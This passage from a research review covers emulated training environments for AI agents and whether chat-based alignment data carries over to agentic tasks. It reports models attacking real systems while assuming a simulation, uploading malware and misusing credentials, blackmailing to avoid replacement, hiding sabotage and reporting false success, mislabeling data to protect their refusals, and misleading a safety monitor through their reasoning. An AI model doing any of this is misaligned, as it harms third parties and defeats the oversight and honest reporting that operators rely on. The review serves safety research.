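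| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Tasks with two apps | Tasks with three apps |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning in the real environment | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning with the emulator | 64.7% | 34.5% |

The emulator's lead is small. The scores in the paper are consistent with test sets of 51 and 55 tasks. If those are the sizes, the emulator leads by about two tasks in the first column and three in the second.

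The researchers attribute this to the emulator's more helpful error messages. When the agent scheduled a meeting badly, the real software returned a fixed failure notice, while the emulator returned a message explaining that the meeting overlapped with a lunch break. So an agent can learn more from a less realistic environment. But this help could be a drawback for safety, because an agent that has always received an explanation when it oversteps may not learn to notice the problem by itself, and a real payment system won't return a message saying that the owner would have objected.

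Chen and colleagues trained their emulator instead of just prompting an existing model. Their system, DreamGym, uses an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on recorded interactions to predict what happens after each action. The model reasons about the consequences before making its prediction, and it can look up similar past interactions. The system also writes new tasks, based on ones where the agent succeeds about half the time. Chen and colleagues argue that training environments don't have to be perfectly realistic, as long as the experience is varied and informative and effects follow from their causes.

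They compared three kinds of reinforcement learning, using three small models and two training algorithms. The table shows each kind's average success rate over the six combinations of model and algorithm, calculated from their results.

| Training | Real steps during reinforcement learning | WebShop (shopping) | ALFWorld (household tasks) | WebArena (websites) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real environment only | 80,000 | 64.2% | 69.5% | 6.4% |
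| Emulator only | 0 | 62.5% | 63.9% | 11.8% |
| Emulator first, then real environment | 5,000 | 70.2% | 70.9% | 12.2% |

Emulation alone came close to training in the real environment for shopping but was clearly behind on household tasks. The mixed design had the best average in all three environments with a sixteenth of the real steps, but training only in the real environment was slightly ahead in three of the 18 individual comparisons. The zero in the second row excludes the recorded real interactions that the emulator had learned from.

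The WebArena result needs the most caution. The paper's text reports success above 30%, but its table shows 9% to 15%. WebArena is also hard to reset and wasn't built for reinforcement learning, so the real-environment baseline was weak.

Consistency and reasoning still mattered. When the emulator predicted results without reasoning first, the agent's success rate fell from 63.9% to 55.8% in WebShop and from 13.3% to 7.3% in WebArena.

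The Chinese company Moonshot used simulated tools for much of the tool-use training of its 2025 model, Kimi K2. It used real sandboxes for programming, where running the code shows whether it works.

Neither Li and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues measured safety. Both studies gave the agent a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, so an agent that finished a job by using someone else's account would have received the full reward. The agents in *AgentDoG 1.5* were tested for safety, but their training environments were programs rather than language models.

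Even if task skills transfer well to real tools, safe behavior may not. An agent can learn to search a shop from thousands of slightly wrong examples because most of the errors have nothing to do with searching. Safe behavior depends more on what emulators get wrong. An agent learns that an action has unwanted consequences only if the environment shows them, and the models in *EnvSimBench* left out side effects most often. A direct test would train one agent with emulated tools and another with real ones on the same tasks, then count each agent's unauthorized actions in real software.

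### When the model suspects a simulation

Even a perfectly consistent emulator might not produce safe agents if those agents behave differently when they think nothing is real. Four cybersecurity incidents, described in an assessment Anthropic published in September 2026, show why this is a concern. Claude models broke into outside systems during tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet.

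In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In its reasoning, it repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real.

Anthropic tested how sincere this was by rerunning the model from points in the transcript with edited evidence. Clearer evidence that the internet was real barely changed what the model did, though it acknowledged possible harm more often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same tool results without the preceding history were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning the model interpreted evidence in whatever way justified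 continuing.

A model can do harm without believing it is in a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise and attacked it. An internal research model first concluded that it was working in a replica of the entire internet, then realized its mistake and stopped. It may have stopped by luck, because it continued the attack in most reruns.

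Anthropic found no single root cause for this. It suggests that models may lean toward assuming a simulation when they are unsure, because so many of their training environments are simulated, but the training records give this hypothesis only limited support. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behavior on the grounds that nothing was real. In one, it bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox. Many of these episodes came from faulty tasks whose intended solution was unavailable.

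The rate of this excuse in the affected groups of tasks fell from 0.65% early in training to 0.14% late. It should have risen if training had rewarded the excuse. Claude Opus 5 had a higher late rate, 0.21%, but behaved much better than Mythos 5 in later tests, so the rate of the excuse in training is a poor predictor of recklessness afterwards.

Those later tests have the same problem as simulated training data. Anthropic recreated the scenario with a simulated internet and counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity or planting malicious software. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In every harmful run, the model had concluded that at least part of the situation was fake, and it was right. The rate of harm in this test can therefore be written as

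$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{believes it's fake})\times P(\text{harm}\mid\text{believes it's fake})$$

The newer models were less likely to decide that the situation was fake, and less likely to do harm when they did. But the test can't show what the models would do on the real internet, where the right conclusion is that the situation is real.

In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models' awareness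 that they were being evaluated.

A model may learn from training data to be careful only in situations that look like training. Emulators could make this worse, because a deleted file that reappears is a clue that nothing is real. Messages from supposed people that read like a language model's writing are another clue, and Anthropic mentions them as a weakness of its own tests. Nobody has yet measured whether removing such clues from training environments makes agents safer outside training.

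Developers can also train the model to act carefully whether or not it believes the situation is real. Anthropic has evidence that simulated training can help. It continued training a partly trained version of Mythos 5 with additional alignment environments. Some of these make a task impossible for a legitimate reason and reward the model only if it accepts failure instead of trying to get around the obstacle. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, the average score for biased reasoning fell from 5.2 to 2.8. The released Mythos 5, which had trained without these environments, scored 4.1. But this evaluation was also simulated, so the improvement on real systems could be smaller.

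A model's belief that its environment is simulated can also mislead a judge. In the PyPI incident, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to accept that the environment was simulated. The monitor flagged about 50% when it saw the same record without the reasoning. A judge used to filter agent trajectories could make the same mistake, so the pipeline should also have it score the actions without the reasoning.

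## Must alignment data resemble the situations it is meant to cover?

Alignment data can work without sharing the format of the situations it is meant to cover. In several 2026 experiments, training on single-turn chats made models behave much better as agents or under multi-turn attack. But the data that worked best for agents dealt with the same kind of failure as the tests and had unusually good replies. Anthropic's newer models, which had such training, also misbehave in situations the older tests left out.

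One position is that developers have to train safety in every format where they need it, because some models refuse a request in chat and then carry it out with tools. On this view, a developer would prepare the payment agent for the email at step 19 by generating thirty-step runs that contain such emails.

The opposing position is that a model learns principles from well-chosen data and then applies them in formats it never trained on. A developer could write chats in which an office manager asks whether to pay an urgent invoice while the owner is unreachable, and the assistant explains why the missing approval matters. This would be much cheaper and might also help in situations nobody foresaw.

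### The blackmail tests

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether 16 models would harm the company they worked for without anyone asking them to. Each model played Alex, an agent that reads a fictional company's email and, in most versions, had been told to serve American interests. Alex learned from the emails that the company was changing direction and would replace it that day, and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Other emails ruled out gentler options, for example by showing that the rest of the board was unreachable.

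Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80%, GPT-4o in 15% and Llama 4 Maverick in none. When the emails contained neither a threat to the model nor a conflict with its goal, no model misbehaved. Most of the experiments supplied the emails as text instead of making the model click through a mailbox, so they mainly tested a single decision rather than behavior over a long run.

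In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues attributed Claude 4's behavior in the email scenario to a gap in its safety training. The alignment data consisted overwhelmingly of chats without tools, which had been enough while people used the models mainly for chat. They think the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI in fiction might. In a related sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

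The researchers also considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behavior, or whether training in other skills had generalized badly. They doubt both explanations, partly because more reinforcement learning improved a smaller model's alignment. But that run used only environments aimed at harmlessness, so it's weak evidence about the training that taught Claude 4 its other skills.

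### Training on situations like the test

Kutasov and colleagues first tried data that closely matched the tests. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of honeypots in which the assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a competing AI. They then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which, according to a judge model, the assistant had not taken the unethical option.

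The table shows the average misalignment rate on three tests, which covered blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Data added to Sonnet 4's training | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, ordinary replies | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, replies with fuller ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
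| Chat advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of the right action, in situations close to the ones the training was meant to cover, removed only a third of the misbehavior. To get better replies, the researchers gave a model extra instructions, then deleted those instructions before training. The most effective instructions told the model to admit uncertainty, work openly within the rules, and argue against a rule it found unjust but leave the decision to humans.

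Two sample replies show the difference. In one, written without the extra instructions, an assistant that assesses damaged ships declines to sabotage a rival system but spends most of its reasoning on its own goals. In the other, written with them, an assistant works out that changing performance data would falsify records. It plans to finish its urgent work, document the unfair comparison and raise it through proper channels. Both assistants did the right thing, so a filter based only on actions would keep both replies.

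### Advice to a user with a dilemma

The 3 million tokens of advice chats achieved as much as 85 million tokens of honeypots. In the advice chats, the user faces a dilemma over whether to reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and the assistant only gives advice.

In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defenses should be able to affect more than 10% of the network without human approval. Attackers are exploiting the delay that approval causes, but an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers. Claude declines to pick a number and suggests allowing instant responses where the effects are small and easy to reverse, keeping human approval where they are serious, and finding out whether the approval process could be faster.

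These chats came from the six-step pipeline in which Claude improves each prompt and finally rewrites each reply to fit the constitution. The prompt improvements removed signs that a user was generated, such as introducing themselves by name or explaining far more than a real person would, but skipping these improvements made little difference to the misalignment rate.

Without the rewriting of replies, the rate was 19%, barely better than with no extra training. Chats about dilemmas therefore aren't enough by themselves.

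The 19% result also gives some support to format matching. Those unrevised replies and the honeypot replies that reached 3% both came from a model with extra instructions, yet the honeypots did far better. The comparison is rough, because the instructions differed and the honeypot set was probably about ten times as large. Kutasov and colleagues don't report a honeypot set with revised replies, which would show how much worse chat data does.

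### Documents, stories and unused tools

Some of the data that helped was not conversational. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on generated documents about Claude's constitution, written like blog posts, academic papers or podcast transcripts. They added fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, most of them unrelated to blackmail. The largest mixture lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

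The stories can describe a character's reasons for a decision as well as its actions. Many also show an AI setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation. The researchers don't know whether this emphasis on psychological health matters, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would work as well.

Documents taught the content of the constitution better than chats with the same information, and the gains survived reinforcement learning on harmlessness. However, documents seem to be an inefficient way to change behavior. The blackmail rate was still falling at 350 million tokens, over 100 times the size of the advice set. The two experiments started from different models, so this comparison isn't exact.

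The experiment that added unused tool definitions to harmlessness chats tested the effect of format more directly. Its small gain suggests that a model may benefit from seeing tool definitions during safety training even if it never has to use the tools. However, the more varied system prompts could also explain the gain.

### Why the results support both positions

Claude 4 failed in an agent's dilemma despite a great deal of safety training in chat, which supports matching the format of training data to the situations it is meant to cover. But the advice data is evidence for teaching principles, since this small amount of chat did prepare Sonnet 4 for the same dilemma.

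These findings are compatible if the old and new chats differed in content. Most of the older reinforcement learning environments contained a harmful request or a jailbreak attempt. But nobody asks the payment agent or the email agent to do harm, and they have to decide whether a good end justifies breaking a rule. In the advice chats, the user faces that decision instead of the model.

Kutasov and colleagues describe the advice data as far from the test distribution, which is true of its format, but they chose its subject with the test in mind. They started with a summary of the behavior that worried them, a model's willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests, and asked for relevant principles from the constitution. So the experiment shows that what a model learns from chat data can carry over to agentic situations when the developer already knows what the model needs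 to learn. It's weaker evidence that training on general good advice would prevent failures nobody has thought of.

### When the training data spoils the test

If a developer trains a model on situations like those in the test, its behavior may improve in those situations and little elsewhere. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of runs in each of 50 kinds of dilemma, and the developer tests three of them. The test result, 20%, is then a good estimate for the other 47. If training brings the rate in the three tested kinds to zero and changes nothing else, the average over all 50 is still 18.8%, but the test result is 0% and the developer can no longer use it to notice the problem.

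Kutasov and colleagues report that training on honeypots didn't reduce misbehavior on a broader automated assessment, whereas the model trained on advice had the best overall score there. The advice result is more informative because that model hadn't practiced what the blackmail test measured.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on such honeypots. Their scores on the blackmail tests therefore don't measure how they behave in situations kept out of training. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which had no honeypot training.

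Sonnet 4.5's good score also depended partly on the model recognizing the test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment in which suppressing the model's internal representations of being evaluated raised its blackmail rate on the original scenario from 0% to about 7%. Practice on honeypots could plausibly make a model better at recognizing them, but this experiment doesn't show how Sonnet 4.5 came to recognize the test.

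### Teaching the reasons before the behavior

Examples of good behavior usually fit more than one principle. If a payment agent's training data shows it holding back every unapproved payment to a new account, the model could learn to respect the owner's authority or just to distrust new accounts. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried to influence which principle a model learns by training it, after pretraining and before fine-tuning, on documents that explain the intended behavior and the reasons for it.

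To show this effect, researchers trained two copies of Llama-3.1-8B on different documents. One set explained certain cheese preferences by affordability, and the other explained them by a liking for American things. The researchers then trained both copies on identical chats that expressed those preferences. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

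Li and colleagues then ran a safety experiment. The documents explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why a good end may not justify harmful means. They fine-tuned the model on single-turn conversations and tested it in agentic misalignment scenarios, where it could leak data or endanger an employee to avoid replacement.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, misalignment rate | Qwen3-32B, misalignment rate |
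|---|---|---|
| Before | 68% | 54% |
| Single-turn chats with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then single-turn chats | 5% | 7% |

The chats alone removed about three-quarters of the misbehavior in Qwen3, but less than a third in Qwen2.5. Adding the documents helped less as the number of chats grew. With as many as 80,000 chats, Qwen3's misbehavior approached zero without the documents, provided that the replies included reasoning. So a large amount of single-turn data can be enough for this test, and the documents mainly reduce how much of it a developer needs.

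Explaining the rules also made Qwen2.5 less likely to misuse them. After training on documents that stated only rules, it used its safety policies to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. Adding explanations reduced that to 2%, while adding more detailed rules instead, for the same total length, reduced it to 12%.

Documents about good AIs don't reliably have this effect. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), OpenAI trained a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which AIs choose the aligned action. It trained a second copy on documents in which AIs misbehave, and skipped this stage for a third. All three then received reasoning training but no safety training.

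The documents affected the models' answers to multiple-choice questions close to the documents' subject. On agentic tests, which included secret rule-breaking and cheating on impossible programming tasks, the three models' average scores didn't differ significantly. On one chat test, the model trained on documents about misbehaving AIs did better than the one trained on documents about good ones.

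OpenAI's negative result doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, who got their large gains only by combining documents with alignment fine-tuning. Their documents also explained a particular set of principles, while OpenAI used existing fictional scenarios. But the result came from a different laboratory using different tests, and it is a reason not to expect just any large collection of uplifting stories to protect an agent.

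### From one turn to many

Multi-turn attacks are a different test of the same dispute. *TRACE*, released in October 2026, trains on 400 single-turn preference pairs and tests on seven multi-turn attacks. Its theory separates the subject of the training data from its format. With $R$ as the expected number of unsafe replies in a conversation after training, the result is

$$R \le \left[1-\rho\left(1-e^{2\varepsilon-\Delta}\right)\right]B+L$$

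- $B$ is the risk before training. It adds up the probability that the original model would give to unsafe tokens at every point the trained model reaches.
- $\rho$ is the share of that risk at points where a training request expressed the same harmful aim. This is a kind of topic coverage.
- $\Delta$ measures how strongly training suppresses unsafe tokens after those single requests, by a factor of at least $e^{\Delta}$.
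- $\varepsilon$ limits how much the conversation changes the unsafe probabilities compared with the matching single request, by a factor of up to $e^{\varepsilon}$ before training and again after it. This measures the cost of the difference in format.
- $L$ is any increase in risk at points the training data doesn't cover.

Suppose the training requests cover 80% of the risk, training makes unsafe tokens 20 times less likely, and a conversation can change the probabilities by a factor of 2. Then $e^{2\varepsilon-\Delta}$ is $4/20 = 0.2$, and the bracket is $1-0.8\times0.8=0.36$. If nothing leaks, at most 36% of the risk remains. If a conversation can change the probabilities by a factor of 5, the same term is $25/20=1.25$, the bracket rises to 1.2, and the theorem no longer guarantees any improvement.

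Single-turn data can therefore be enough if a conversation doesn't change the model's response to a harmful aim too much. The theorem can't show whether this is true of a real model. It also measures $B$ on the trained model's conversations, so a smaller bound doesn't strictly prove that the trained model is safer in those conversations than the original model was in its own.

The training method compares the model with a copy whose refusal direction has been removed, and gives extra weight to the parts of a safe reply that lead up to tokens where the two differ. It also suppresses likely alternatives to the harmful tokens in the rejected reply, to keep the model from expressing the same content in other words.

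Across five models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, the average attack success rate was 29% with *TRACE*, compared with 52% for the best rival method on each model. All methods used the same 400 pairs. On Llama-3.1-8B, standard DPO lowered the average only from 60% to 59%, while *TRACE* lowered it to 27%. When conventional single-turn training fails in conversation, the cause may therefore be the training method as well as the data.

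Even with the method, X-Teaming, an attack that adapts to the model's replies, succeeded 54% of the time on average. Llama-3.1-8B also refused 17.2% of safe prompts that sound dangerous, up from 5.5%. A weaker setting lowered this refusal rate to 12.2% but raised the average attack success rate to 31%.

Some of the published comparison figures look like copying mistakes. The untrained 27-billion-parameter Qwen-3.5 has exactly the same seven attack success rates as the untrained Llama-3.1-8B, and several rival methods have identical scores on one attack for Gemma and a smaller Qwen. The comparisons within Llama are probably more reliable.

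*TRACE* also doesn't show that single-turn data is as good as multi-turn data, because it never trains on conversations. In SaFeR-Steer's controlled comparison, multi-turn data did much better. The theory relies on matching each dangerous point to a harmful request in the training data. This works when a bookkeeper spreads a fraud over eight messages, but not for the payment agent, because its user has no harmful aim.

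### Failures that the newer training didn't prevent

Anthropic has used the methods from "Teaching Claude Why" in every released model since Opus 4.5. Lynch and colleagues looked for new failures in those models and in competing models. They wrote fictional workplaces and used Petri, a tool in which a model plays the people and systems around the agent being tested.

In one scenario, an AI company plans to remove a model's ability to report on itself, and its research agent has already objected. In another, the founder of a failing startup asks an agent to hide a $35,000 personal payment from investors. In a third, a company publishes a misleading safety result. The table shows how many of 20 runs ended in each failure. The last column comes from a separate experiment with 90 calls per model.

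| Model | Blocked or changed the experiment without permission | Tampered with the startup's records | Leaked confidential information | Labeled transcripts wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 8 | 1 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 82% |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 13 | 0 | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 | 6 | 1 | 1% |

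Gemini hid what it had done in 11 of its 19 interventions, for example by replacing the experiment's data with zeros and then reporting a successful run. The Claude models in the table always told the team. In the third scenario, after the system blocked its attempt to email outside auditors, Opus 4.5 gave the evidence to a frightened junior employee and helped them word a question about it for a channel shared with safety researchers at other labs.

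The labeling experiment is directly relevant to generated training data. Opus 4.8, the judge model, read transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, and labeled whether Sonnet had complied. When told that "noncompliant" transcripts would be used to train such refusals away, Opus gave the wrong label in 74% of calls. When the stated consequence was reversed, it gave the wrong label in 3%.

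A stricter definition of compliance raised Opus 4.8's share of correct labels to 92%, while several other Claude models often refused to label at all. Even with an option to decline, Opus 4.8 still gave the wrong label in 17% of calls under the looser definition. A pipeline that uses a model as a judge should therefore define its labels narrowly and not tell the judge what the labels are for.

These failures suggest that a model can apply a principle in a new situation without applying the limits on it. Under its constitution, Claude should also prefer cautious responses, such as raising concerns or declining, to drastic action on its own. In the labeling job, the models seem to have applied their concern for ethics more readily than that restraint. But no experiment shows that the advice chats or documents caused this, and a developer who trained only on matching formats would probably not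 have included this job either.

The search also makes such failures look more common than they are. Lynch and colleagues adjusted the scenarios until they found interesting behavior, mostly in a few models. For the labeling task, they chose transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend, so the low rates for GPT-5.5 and Gemini may not hold for other subjects. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

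Failures also occur outside Anthropic's own tests. In a UK AI Security Institute test that Anthropic later assessed, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions while working on an ordinary cybersecurity exercise, even though it faced no threat of replacement. Its safeguards against cyber misuse were switched off, but they don't train a model to stay within the scope of a task.

### One laboratory, mostly its own tests

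Nearly all the evidence that chat data can fix an agent's behavior comes from Anthropic. Li and Wichers worked in its fellows program, and their three co-authors, all from Anthropic, also contributed to "Teaching Claude Why". Both studies used variants of the same test scenarios, so neither independently confirms the other.

The controlled experiments mostly used Sonnet- and Haiku-sized models, plus the two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models. Anthropic's larger models also improved, and Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the agentic misalignment tests, but the company changed other parts of their training at the same time. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they lack systematic evidence on how the methods scale, and that a score of zero on these tests doesn't rule out harmful behavior elsewhere.

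Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes pervasive misalignment from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in some situations, and treats the second as a separate danger. It rates the expected harm from unknown severe cases of context-dependent misalignment as low, but lists among its limitations the possibility that such misalignment is harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

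The evaluation group METR reviewed this part of the report in October 2026 (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and not because of safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.
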